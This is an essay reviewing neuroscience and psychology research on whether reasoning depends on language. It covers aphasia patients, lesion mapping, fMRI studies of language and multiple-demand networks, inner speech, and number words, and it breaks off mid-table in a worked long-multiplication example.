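The 2015 paper repeated the card-sorting test with 81 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 out of 6 sorts, compared with 4.4 for those without. Scores had a correlation of 0.46 with comprehension after adjusting for age, education and other factors, so comprehension accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation. Of the seven patients with the worst comprehension, who had Wernicke's aphasia or a related type, nearly all completed the first sort but none completed a second. They don't seem to have misunderstood the instructions, since nearly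 all of them got that far.

A second experiment in that paper gave 60 patients the picture-story task. Those with aphasia averaged 35 percent and the rest averaged 61 percent. On a task that requires less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a drawing, the averages were 49 and 69 percent. Only the first difference was significant after adjustments, and Baldo and colleagues conclude that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. But the raw gaps of 26 and 20 points are fairly close, and a significant result on one task and a non-significant one on another don't show that the effects differ. A face-matching task supports their conclusion better, because the two groups scored almost the same on it, at 81 and 84 percent.

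Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) notes that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial trouble with numbers. In *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) tested 104 survivors of left-sided strokes. People with more severe aphasia did worse with exact numbers, but severity was not associated with how well they judged which of two clouds had more dots.

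The scoring made part of this result almost inevitable. The score for exact numbers combined four measures, two of which tested language because patients had to understand spoken numbers. S.A. would have lost points on those two as well. The other two measures were simple calculations, which patients had to do without pen and paper, whereas Varley and colleagues had let their patients write down intermediate results. Duricy and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks may explain the conflict. Being able to write could be an important difference, because people often hold partial results in mind by repeating them silently. Someone who has lost that ability could still know how to do a sum but need to write down the partial results.

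Another explanation, from Baldo and colleagues, is that the famous case studies tested the wrong patients. S.A. and others like him match words to pictures well, and may still be able to talk to themselves in some form. Many agrammatic patients in the larger samples also reasoned well, so Baldo and colleagues agree that reasoning doesn't depend on grammar. They think core language, their term for the ability to formulate and understand meaningful speech, helps people reason. They searched their card-sorting data for patients with severely impaired comprehension who still solved problems well, and found none.

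This objection is a good one. The patient studies have refuted the claim that reasoning requires working grammar, but not the claim that it requires word meanings, because the patients with detailed scores kept many of those. Baldo and colleagues themselves say that language is not "absolutely indispensable" to reasoning.

### Damage to neighbouring areas

The standard reply to the group studies is that a stroke cuts off blood to a region of the brain regardless of what its parts do. Kean and colleagues point out that language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a large stroke is likely to damage both. People with severe aphasia would then tend to reason badly even if neither language nor reasoning depended on the other.

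The size of the injuries makes this plausible. In the picture-story experiment, the average damage was 136 cubic centimetres in patients with aphasia and about 32 in those without. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the amount of tissue lost but not for its location. They acknowledge that separate but overlapping networks could produce their results.

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested the reply by taking the location of damage into account. They used brain scans of healthy people to map the probability that each small piece of the brain belongs to the language network, and made a second map for the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. For each of 80 patients with brain damage, they added up each map's probabilities across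 the damaged pieces. An injury in the centre of the language network therefore produced a higher language total than one beside it.

They then estimated how far each patient's problem-solving ability had fallen by comparing results on two tests, one with shapes and one with sets of letters, with what they would expect from the patient's age and earlier intelligence.

| Damage to | Correlation with change in problem solving | Correlation with verbal fluency |
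|---|---|---|
| Multiple demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language network | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Greater damage to the multiple demand network predicted a greater loss of problem-solving ability, even after the researchers accounted for damage to the language network. Damage to the language network did not predict this loss, even among the 46 patients with left-sided injuries. It did predict how many words beginning with a given letter patients could think of in a minute, so the map of the language network was accurate enough to predict at least one ability.

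A separate study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, also links poor reasoning to damage away from most of the language network. It tested 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people on difficult matrix puzzles. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and the effect was stronger when the damage was on the right, whereas language is mostly on the left.

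These results support the reply, but they don't fully answer the objection. Woolgar and colleagues excluded anyone with overt aphasia, so their sample did not include the patients whom Baldo and colleagues consider decisive. The study shows that moderate damage to the language network does not detectably reduce problem-solving ability, but losing nearly all of the network still could. The researchers also used tests of reading aloud to estimate patients' earlier intelligence, which may have biased the results. If damage to language areas had made patients worse at reading, the researchers would have underestimated their earlier ability and so missed some of their decline.

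To settle the matter, researchers would need patients with severe loss of word meaning whose injuries spare the multiple demand network. If these patients reasoned well on tasks like card sorting, the objection would fail. Such patients are rare, and Baldo and colleagues took many years to gather even a few with severely impaired comprehension.

### What the newest cases leave out

Kean and colleagues tested only two patients because so few people have aphasia this severe. They argue that milder cases would tell us less, since those patients might be reasoning with the language they had left. That is a reasonable defence when testing the claim that reasoning requires language. But two men can't show how often reasoning survives severe aphasia. S.A. has also featured in this research for decades, so the literature covers fewer people than the number of papers suggests.

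The patient study also provides little evidence about pure deduction, where a conclusion follows with certainty from given premises. Finding a hidden rule is induction, and matrix puzzles mix induction with deduction, because a person guesses the pattern and then rules out the answers that don't fit. Classic deductive problems are written as sentences ("If the block is large, then it is not yellow"), so patients who can't understand sentences can't do them. To study deduction on its own, Kean and colleagues had to rely on brain scans of healthy people.

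Both men had also used language for more than forty years before they lost it. They learned to count, calculate and look for patterns from teachers who explained things in words. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may matter when children learn about numbers, and that grammar might help children learn mathematics, even if adults can later manage without either. The cases of S.A. and G.S. show what an adult can do after losing grammar, but not whether someone who never had language would have learned to do the same.

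## Which brain areas work during reasoning

The patients S.A. and G.S. show that an adult can reason after losing grammar, but people who still have grammar might use it to reason. A healthy person could, for example, solve the number-list puzzles partly in words. Brain imaging can test this by showing whether healthy people's language areas become more active when they reason.

### How researchers find the language network

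Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner's signal from that part rises by a percent or two. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026), each voxel was two millimetres across and held well over a hundred thousand neurons, and the scanner covered the whole brain every two seconds.

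The exact position of the language areas differs from person to person, so researchers have to find them in each participant with a *functional localiser*, a short task that activates those areas. In the standard version, participants read sentences one word at a time, such as "The speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting", and strings of invented words, such as "las tuping cusarists fick prell". Both involve looking at letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so a voxel that responds more to the sentences is probably involved in processing language.

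The researchers then search five large zones on the left side of the brain, three frontal and two temporal, which they drew from the scans of 220 other people. In each zone, they keep the 10 percent of voxels that most clearly respond more to sentences than to the control condition. Together, these voxels make up that person's language network. Researchers measure the network's response to language in data they did not use to choose the voxels, because voxels that responded more to sentences by chance would otherwise inflate the result.

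Older studies skipped this step and averaged all the participants' brain scans together, which can make two neighbouring areas look like one. Suppose a reasoning area lies a centimetre in front of a language area in every participant, but both areas lie further forward in some people than in others. The two areas will overlap on the average map even though they don't overlap in anybody's brain.

*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews the evidence that the brain's language areas form a single system. These areas are strongly interconnected, they respond to both spoken and written language, and damage to them impairs language.

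A second localiser finds the multiple demand network. Squares light up in a grid, and participants have to remember the positions of either four squares or eight. The voxels that respond more to eight belong to the network. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) gave people seven demanding tasks and found that the activity overlapped in frontal and parietal regions of each person's brain.

### Separating reasoning from reading

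Many reasoning problems consist of sentences, so the language network will respond to them whether or not it does any of the reasoning. To separate reasoning from reading, researchers compare a hard problem with an easy one that takes the same amount of reading. In *Functional neuroanatomy of deductive inference*, Monti, Osherson and colleagues used arguments that differed in how much deduction they required but were matched in linguistic complexity. The language network should respond more to the hard arguments if it does the deducing, and about equally to both if it only reads them.

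Kean and colleagues applied this design to syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An example premise is "If the block is large, then it is not yellow". When told that the block is large, most people see immediately that it isn't yellow. This form of argument is called *modus ponens*. When told instead that the block is yellow, they can conclude that it isn't large, but this form, *modus tollens*, takes longer and causes more mistakes, even though the sentences are almost identical.

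### Rules, syllogisms and patterns

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults (average age 27) for the imaging half of their study. All of them did both localisers, 23 did the syllogisms, and 17 did each of the other two tasks.

One of these was a version of the number-list task that the patients had done on paper. Participants had eight attempts to work out each rule. A diagram then showed them the answer, and they applied the rule to two more lists. Subtracting brain activity in the second stage from activity in the first removes what is due to looking, typing and applying the rule, and leaves what is due to discovering it.

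In the matrix task, participants saw four images and picked the one that didn't belong. They could solve the easy problems at a glance, because three of the images might show the same shape, but they had to find a rule to solve the hard ones.

The table gives the language network's average response, as a percentage change from the signal while participants looked at a fixation mark on a blank screen.

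| Comparison | Response to the control condition | Added response to the critical condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences against nonwords | 0.74 | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Discovering a rule against applying it | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard syllogisms against easy ones | 1.94 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard patterns against easy ones | −0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Harder syllogisms and patterns did not significantly increase the response, even though participants were slower and less accurate on them. Discovering a rule did increase it significantly, but only by about a sixth as much as sentences did. Adding the two columns gives a total response of 0.40 while people searched for a rule, less than the 0.74 while they read meaningless strings.

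Syllogisms were the only reasoning task that produced a large response in the language network (first column). The response was 1.94 for the easy syllogisms and 1.90 for the hard ones, not far below the 2.29 for ordinary sentences. Participants had to read the premises before they could reason about them, and Kean and colleagues suggest that the language network works out who or what is related to what, then passes the result to another system.

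Half of the syllogisms used invented words ("If the tep is ag"). Language areas usually respond less to sentences with invented words than to sentences with real ones, but here they responded about equally to both. Kean and colleagues speculate that people treated real words like "block" and invented words like "tep" as placeholders, because their meanings made no difference to the answer.

Other areas did respond to the extra reasoning. The multiple demand network was more active when people were discovering rules and solving hard patterns (p < 0.001 for both). It did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, which is surprising because it is known to respond to difficulty. Kean and colleagues searched the rest of the brain and found several frontal and parietal areas that responded more to the hard syllogisms.

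In a 2025 preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, Kean's group describes frontal areas separate from both networks. These areas respond to deduction, induction, matrix problems, multiplication and division. Induction may therefore draw on both these areas and the multiple demand network, which would make the split between induction and deduction less sharp than the syllogism result suggests.

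Researchers agree more on which brain areas are not involved in deduction than on which are. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, mapped brain injuries and located deduction in the right frontal lobe. An earlier review, *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, describes a different injury study in which right frontal damage did not impair deduction, but patients with left frontal damage and poor working memory had trouble with it.

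### Earlier evidence on logic, mathematics, code and other minds

Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, compared logical and linguistic inference in the same fifteen volunteers. The volunteers judged whether one statement followed from another. Some pairs depended on words like "if", "or" and "not", such as "If both X and Z then not Y", which implies "If Y then either not X or not Z". Other pairs depended on who did what to whom, such as "It was X that Y saw Z take", which implies "Z was seen by Y taking X". The volunteers also judged whether the same statements were grammatical, which required reading but no inference.

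Linguistic inferences, about who did what to whom, increased activity in the classic language regions, including those around Broca's and Wernicke's areas. Logical inferences instead increased activity in two other frontal areas, one towards the front of the left hemisphere and one near the midline. Both kinds of inference also activated frontal and parietal areas that Monti and colleagues describe as general support. The volunteers got 75 percent of the logical problems right and 90 percent of the linguistic ones, so the logical problems being too easy doesn't explain why they didn't increase activity in the language regions.

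Kean and colleagues find this result hard to interpret. Judging who did what to whom in an awkward sentence takes mental effort as well as knowledge of grammar, so the comparison may have included areas that respond to effort along with the language network. Monti and colleagues also took the locations of their brain regions from earlier studies rather than identifying them in each volunteer. Even so, the later study avoided both problems and found much the same result for deduction.

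Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher ran the first broad test with individual localisers in 2011. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* (Fedorenko, 2014) summarises the results. The language regions did not respond to arithmetic, working memory tasks, or tasks that require suppressing a habit, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. The one exception was a region in the left middle frontal gyrus, close to parts of the multiple demand network.

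Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012) studied algebra and again found it separate from language. Amalric and Dehaene found that mathematical knowledge has its own cortical network. A frontal and parietal network is again the main candidate for discovering number rules. Liang, Jia and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Activity in the fronto-parietal network indicates numerical inductive reasoning beyond calculation* that this network's activity reflects more than the arithmetic involved.

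Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, found that understanding code depends mainly on the same kind of general-purpose brain areas as other demanding tasks. Programs are written in symbols, often with English words, and follow a strict grammar, so reading code would be a likely candidate if any reasoning outside ordinary speech used the language network.

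A second group found a similar result in 15 programmers, each with at least five years' experience. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020), the areas that responded to code overlapped with those for formal logic, and less with those for mathematics, but were distinct from the language network. Activity patterns in these areas also differed between programs built on a loop and those built on an "if" statement, so they carried information about what the code did.

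Reasoning about other people uses another set of areas. Fedorenko and colleagues, in their paper on language as a tool for communication, describe a theory of mind network that responds when people think about what others believe or want, but not when they process language as such or work on demanding puzzles. Shain, Paunov and colleagues looked for this kind of reasoning in the language network and reported in 2023 that they found no evidence of it.

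Fedorenko co-authored many of these studies, and they use the same localiser, so a flaw in that method would affect them all. The studies by Monti, by Amalric and Dehaene, and by the second group that studied code are more independent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, combined the locations of brain activity reported in 38 articles on deduction. These locations clustered in several areas, including the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. This appears to contradict the studies above.

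There are two likely explanations. The articles used many different baselines, and if a baseline involves less reading than the reasoning task, subtracting it leaves some reading-related activity in the result. The left inferior frontal gyrus is also large enough to contain areas with different functions, and a pooled analysis of group averages can't tell them apart. Monti and colleagues found activity for both of their tasks in one part of it, but the peak for logic was about two centimetres from the peak for language. Both explanations seem plausible to me, but nobody has reanalysed all 38 datasets with individual localisers to test them.

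### When language areas respond without words

The language network is active during some tasks without words. In the imaging half of *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, 21 people looked at line drawings of events that were either plausible, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, or implausible, such as the criminal arresting the officer. In some blocks they judged whether the event was plausible, and in others whether the drawing was drifting left or right. The two judgements were about equally hard, but all the language regions responded more during the plausibility judgement. They also did so, more strongly, for written descriptions of the same events.

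S.A. and P.R., two men who had lost much of their language network, judged the same drawings. S.A. got 91 percent right and P.R. 85 percent, compared with an average of 96 percent for healthy people. When they had to match the drawings to sentences, their scores fell to 61 and 46 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. So the network was active in healthy people during a task that the two men could do fairly well without most of it. The researchers suggest that healthy people partly put the pictures into words, which gives them a second source of information. That might explain why the patients scored slightly lower, and P.R.'s score was low enough to suggest that the second source helps somewhat.

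Sueoka, Paunov and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, found a similar response when people had no judgement task to do. They measured how similarly activity in the language areas rose and fell across people. Activity was more similar during meaningful clips without words than during a music clip, but much less similar than during language. The language network may therefore respond somewhat to meaning in general, and number lists and abstract shapes would hardly trigger that response. Findings about formal logic may not carry over to reasoning about everyday events.

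### What a null result can rule out

As with the patients' scores, a difference can be real without being statistically significant. If the errors are normally distributed, the p-values from Kean and colleagues give a rough range of effects consistent with each result.

| Task | Estimated effect | Approximate 95 percent range | Top of the range, as a share of the sentence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
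| Discovering rules | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 | 31 percent |
| Hard syllogisms | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.19 | 12 percent |
| Hard patterns | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.35 | 22 percent |

The data show that these tasks don't engage the language network as strongly as reading does, but they don't rule out a modest contribution from it. Although only one result is significant, the ranges for rules and patterns overlap so much that there is little reason to think the network responds differently to the two tasks. The true ranges may also be wider, because the statistical model doesn't allow for differences in how strongly people respond to the harder condition. It therefore counts five regions in one brain almost as five separate pieces of evidence, which would also make the p-value for rule discovery too small.

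The small effect for rules may have arisen because people described a rule to themselves once they suspected it ("reverse the numbers"), or because some of the signal came from neighbouring parts of the multiple demand network. The middle frontal region that responded to non-linguistic tasks in 2011 may also have contributed, since it is one of the five regions in the average. None of these explanations requires the language network to discover the rule, but the scans can't exclude the possibility that it helped.

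Subtracting the response to easy syllogisms from the response to hard ones could also hide a contribution from the language network. Easy syllogisms require deduction too, so if the network did the same amount of deducing for both kinds, the subtraction would remove that activity along with the activity from reading. The pattern task is more informative here because it involves no reading. The language network's response stayed close to its resting level for both easy and hard patterns. Rest is an imperfect baseline, though, because people looking at a blank screen may well be talking to themselves.

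fMRI is also slow. The blood response takes several seconds to build and fade, so the scanner can separate the stages of a problem only if they are well spaced. In one experiment described in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, the two premises and the conclusion appeared about four seconds apart, and activity shifted from visual areas towards frontal ones as people combined the premises. Averaging hides shorter events. Suppose someone spends one second in every ten putting a pattern into words, and this activates the language network as strongly as reading a sentence does. If responses simply add up, the average increase would be about 0.16, close to the non-significant 0.15 for hard patterns.

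fMRI would miss brief, scattered use of language, but it can detect rapid language use that is sustained. Tuckute and colleagues showed each word for only a fifth of a second and still measured a clear response in the language network, because the reading continued for nine seconds at a time.

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. These electrodes can track brain activity over thousandths of a second, and researchers have used them to study how people read sentences. Writing about reasoning in July 2026, Kean and colleagues said they knew of no unambiguous evidence that people rely on words or grammar to think, but that such recordings might still show people doing so briefly. They also cited an experiment that used magnetic stimulation to temporarily disrupt a small part of the brain. Its results agree with Monti's separation of logic from language.

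The localiser also misses some kinds of silent speech. The areas that plan speech movements and recognise speech sounds are separate from the language network, and they respond to nonsense syllables as well as to sentences. Someone who silently repeats "eight, six, three" to remember it could be relying mainly on these areas. That person would be using language as working memory, and low activity in the language network is weak evidence against this. The scans are more direct evidence about whether the reasoning itself is done in words and grammar.

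Brain imaging studies show where reasoning happens better than they show what form it takes. Monti and colleagues point out that people might reason in something like the "logical form" of sentences, a structure that linguists propose underlies what we say, and that areas well beyond the language areas might use this code. Kean and colleagues conclude that logical reasoning has its own format, distinct from natural language. Their results fit that conclusion, but a map of active areas can't distinguish such a format from sentence-like structures processed outside the language areas.

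## What language does for human thought

The aphasia and imaging findings count against the idea that people reason about logic in the words and grammar of a language like English. But Fedorenko and colleagues point out that claims about language and thought vary, including in whether they cover all thought or only certain kinds. Language might be necessary for thinking or only make it faster and more accurate, and it might matter to adults or only to children who are still learning to think. Evidence that refutes one claim may have no bearing on another.

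### Thinking in language

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that all thought requires language. He held that to believe something, a creature has to understand that it could be wrong, and that it can gain this understanding only by interpreting what others say. On this view, a dog barking up a tree doesn't believe that the cat is up there. Aphasia is weak evidence against Davidson, because S.A. had talked with other people for decades before he lost his grammar and could have kept his understanding of error. Animals are stronger evidence against him. Asoulin, in *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), calls the claim far too strong, since even bees navigate by computing the position of the sun. Davidson could reply that a bee computes without believing anything, but his claim would then be about what counts as a belief and would no longer imply that complex reasoning needs words.

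In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers made the narrower claim that the mind has separate systems for separate subjects, such as the shape of a room and the colours of things in it, and that sentences combine what these systems produce ("left of the blue wall"). His best evidence was an experiment by Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson. Adults saw where someone hid an object in a rectangular room with one blue wall, turned around with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings, and then looked for it. The room's shape narrowed the search to two opposite corners, and the blue wall showed which one was right. Most adults found this easy, but when they had to repeat recorded speech while searching, they often went to the opposite corner. Clapping a rhythm affected their searches much less. However, Fedorenko and colleagues list finding one's way among the abilities that can survive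 severe aphasia, which is hard to explain if people need sentences for it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks language is mainly a system for building thoughts, and that speech is a secondary use of it. He uses "language" to mean an operation that joins two items into a unit, which it can then join to further items without limit, rather than a particular language like English or Japanese. His best argument is that this system seems to favour easy computation over easy communication. In "Which book did Mary say that Tom had read?", the words "which book" are the object of "read", but English speakers pronounce them only at the front. Listeners have to work out where the words belong, which would be easier if speakers said them in both places.

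Asoulin defends a version of this view. He argues that the mechanisms underlying language give some human thoughts their structure. For example, anybody who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. He also argues that there is little evidence of the same structure in animals. But he denies that a natural language is the medium of thought, or that thought in general requires one.

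### A code that isn't English

One of Jerry Fodor's arguments for an inner code is that learning English, as Asoulin quotes him, is learning to associate its sentences "with the corresponding thoughts", so the thoughts must already be there. A child who hears the word "cat" has to guess that it refers to, say, the furry animal rather than everything on the carpet. She can't make this guess in English, because she doesn't know English yet. This is a good argument for some code that comes before language. Fodor went much further, concluding that nearly all simple concepts are innate, which many philosophers find absurd for a concept like "carburettor".

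English is also too ambiguous to reason in safely. "Every guard watches a door" could mean that all the guards watch the same door or that each has his own, and the two meanings lead to different conclusions. A person who has one of these thoughts usually knows which one it is. Kean and colleagues suggest that such ambiguities may be one reason the brain keeps logic and language separate.

The researchers also describe several formats that people might use for reasoning. A person told that the cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the fork might picture the three objects in a row and see that the cup is left of the fork. She might instead fit the problem to a template from past experience, or apply rules to abstract symbols. The researchers favour a modern theory related to Fodor's, in which concepts work like parts of small computer programs and can carry probabilities, but their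 own experiments don't test it against the alternatives.

### Words that reshape thought

The psychologist Gary Lupyan argues that names change how people group and perceive things, a claim that doesn't require language to be the medium of thought. In a 2007 experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to learn which of two kinds of imaginary alien were safe to approach. Some participants also learned a made-up name for each kind. The names carried no extra information, since everyone found out after each attempt whether they had been right, but the participants who learned them mastered the task faster. *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Linguistic Influence on Perception*, by Slivac, Hagoort and Flecken, finds that language reliably affects perception, though researchers still disagree about how. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, by Lupyan and colleagues (2026),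 goes further and suggests that language could be a key ingredient in creating such intelligence.

Dedre Gentner, another psychologist, emphasises words for relations. She and Jeffrey Loewenstein showed preschool children two boxes, each with three levels. The experimenter put a card in one box, and the child had to find its counterpart in the same position in the other. Children who had heard words like "top", "middle" and "bottom" did better than those who had heard only "I'm putting it here". Gentner and her colleagues later gave a similar task to deaf children in Turkey who had grown up without a sign language and had invented their own gestures. These children did worse than hearing children, even when the researchers compared children who did equally well on another spatial task.

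These experiments show that language helps people learn. Kean and colleagues agree but deny that this makes language the medium of thought, since people also learn concepts by looking at things and nobody concludes that all thinking is visual. The evidence on whether children need language to reason logically is mixed. Kean and colleagues cite one study in which infants who couldn't yet talk seemed to reason by elimination (if it isn't A, it must be B), and another in which children as old as two and a half failed at simple inferences of this kind. The older children may have lacked the words, or the attention and self-control the task required.

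### The dispute over communication

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) make two arguments. The first is that language and thought can each work well without the other, since some people reason well despite severely damaged language and others speak well but reason poorly. The second is that languages appear to have evolved for efficient communication. For instance, common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. According to Medical Xpress (2024), Fedorenko thinks such features would be irrelevant if language were for inner thought.

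The second argument supports the claim that communication shaped language, but it provides little evidence about what people now use language for. People count on their fingers, for example, even though fingers evolved for grasping. The argument also doesn't directly conflict with Chomsky's, because word length is a feature of spoken language and his claim is about the system behind it.

Watumull (2024) defended Chomsky's view in a reply to the paper, *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. He argues that language creates thoughts instead of expressing existing ones, and he quotes a child who asked, "How can I know what I think till I see what I say?" Many people will recognise the experience. It shows that putting a thought into words can improve it, which Lupyan would also accept, but it doesn't show that the thought began in words.

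Watumull's other complaint is that the 2024 paper fails to define "language", "thought" or "communication". This is somewhat unfair, because Fedorenko and colleagues define language as what lets people produce and understand meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world and reasoning with it. But he does identify a real difference in what the two sides mean by language. For Watumull, language is a mathematical operation inside the mind, logic is a kind of syntax, and most of the reasoning that language supports is unconscious. By this definition, S.A. was using language when he worked out the number rules, even though he had lost his grammar. No evidence from patients could refute this claim, and language in this sense is close to Fodor's inner code.

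Asoulin's paper appeared eight years before the 2024 paper, so it is not a reply to it. *Language is for thought and communication* (Wiltschko, 2022) rejects the choice between the two and argues that language is integral to both. If the claim is only that language helps with thinking, it may well be right, and experiments can test it.

### Keeping the words busy

Researchers use verbal interference experiments to test whether healthy people use words in a task. Participants do the task while repeating a syllable or word, which keeps them from using words for anything else. If they do worse than they do while tapping a rhythm, silent speech was probably helping them.

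Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) describe earlier experiments in which people alternated between two operations, such as adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. Repeating words aloud made people worse at this, but not when a symbol or colour showed them which operation came next. This suggests that they had been using silent speech to remember the next operation ("add, subtract, add") rather than to do the sums.

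Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 interference studies in 2023. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember and sort things that have names, remind themselves what to do, and hold intermediate results in mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about fine visual detail, with understanding other minds, or with combining different kinds of information, the role Carruthers had proposed for it.

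Kean and colleagues think many interference studies are too weak to support even the positive findings. Repeating words may be harder than tapping, in which case it would harm performance on almost any second task. Researchers therefore need to match the verbal and nonverbal tasks for difficulty, show that the verbal one does reliably more harm, and show that the nonverbal one interferes with something else. Repeating "the, the, the" also mainly occupies speech areas outside the language network, so the harm it does is not evidence that the second task uses word meanings or grammar.

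The last criticism strongly challenges the claim that people reason in sentences, but it hardly weakens the claim that people store things by talking to themselves, because the sounds alone may be enough for that.

### Exact numbers without number words

The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson reported in 2008 that some Pirahã speakers used the word closest to "one" for as many as six objects. When the researchers laid out a row of objects, participants could match it almost without error. But when the researchers dropped the objects one by one into a can, participants had to remember how many there were, and their mistakes grew with the number of objects. They seem to have estimated the number. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a "cognitive technology" for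 keeping track of exact quantities over time.

Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors even in the simple matching task, and suggested that earlier participants had benefited from some teaching about numbers. Either way, the Pirahã differ from English speakers in much more than vocabulary. They have little use for exact numbers in daily life, which might explain both the missing words and the errors.

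Two later studies make that explanation less likely. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language. They lived among people who count and handled money, but they could not reliably match sets of more than three objects. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) studied 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who share a culture but differ in how high they can count. They could match sets exactly only for numbers they had words for.

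English speakers can also temporarily lose the ability to keep track of exact numbers. In 2012, Frank, Fedorenko and others gave Americans the Pirahã tasks while the participants repeated speech, and the Americans' errors followed a similar pattern. The researchers made the verbal and nonverbal distractions equally hard for each participant, and only the verbal one had this effect. So at least one study meets the main standard that Kean and colleagues set.

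Fedorenko, Gibson and Piantadosi have produced some of the best evidence that words matter, but the results are compatible with their view if people need a set of symbols and number words are simply the set that most people learn first. Fedorenko and colleagues note that "9" does the same job as "nine" without engaging the language network. S.A. calculated well with digits despite his trouble with number words, but he had learned to count in words as a child. None of this evidence shows that anyone could learn exact numbers without some list of symbols, spoken or otherwise.

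### How often people talk to themselves

Inner speech was present in about a quarter of the moments that the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey sampled in a 2008 study, although many people feel that they think in words all day. The study sampled ten moments from each of 30 students, and the frequency of inner speech varied widely between students. Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments, and they write down what was in their mind just before the beep. An interviewer later helps them separate what they experienced from what they assume they must have experienced.

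*Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2022) found that questionnaires gave frequencies of inner speech two to four times as high as sampling did. People answering a questionnaire have to generalise from memory and may report the common belief that thinking is silent talking. Sampling avoids this problem but still depends on what people notice about their own minds. It also measures only how often inner speech occurs, not whether it contributes to thinking.

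Nedergaard and Lupyan compared how 47 people who report a lot of inner speech and 46 who report little performed on several tasks. They selected both groups from 1,037 people who had completed a questionnaire.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recall five unrelated words in order (average correct) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Recall five words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 |
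| Judge from pictures that "sock" and "clock" rhyme (percent correct) | 92 | 84 |
| Judge from pictures that "drawer" and "door" rhyme | 84 | 78 |
| Alternate adding and subtracting without a cue | 95 | 93 |

People with less inner speech remembered fewer words and made more mistakes about rhymes. They were about as accurate and as fast as the others when switching between adding and subtracting, which is surprising given the interference studies. Both groups took longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog, and the gap was similar in both. Lupyan had expected names to influence this gap.

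People may use different reminders. The University of Copenhagen (2024) reports that some participants tapped their index finger for one kind of problem and their middle finger for the other. On the memory and rhyme tasks, the disadvantage also disappeared among people with little inner speech who talked aloud. But only 13 of the 46 talked aloud on the memory task, and the researchers urge caution about this kind of result. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one in task switching, where almost everyone scored above 90 percent.

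Nedergaard and Lupyan coined the term *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, argues that their study doesn't support the conclusion that such people exist. The objection seems fair, because the questionnaire is about habits and the group with less inner speech may still have had some. But the tasks show that people who rely less on inner speech can do some things just as well and are worse at holding the sounds of words in mind.

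### Storing results outside the reasoning system

Most of these findings are compatible with Kean and colleagues' view that language and reasoning are separate systems that constantly exchange information. People need knowledge and reasoning to decide what to say and to understand what they hear. Words also compress ideas. Someone who has worked out part of a problem can turn the result into a word, a digit or a diagram and set it aside, which frees the reasoning system for the next part.

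Long multiplication shows how much this can help. To multiply 368 by 47, a person first works out 368 × 7 = 2,576, then 368 × 40 = 14,720, and adds them to get 17,296. Each step is easy because it only requires multiplying or adding single digits and carrying. The hard part is remembering the other digits in the meantime. The table shows how many digits the person must hold in mind if they forget each one as soon as they no longer need it.

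| Moment | What she still needs | Digits in mind without paper | Digits in mind with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| After finding 368 × 7 | 2,576, and the 368 and 4 for the next row | 8 | 0 |
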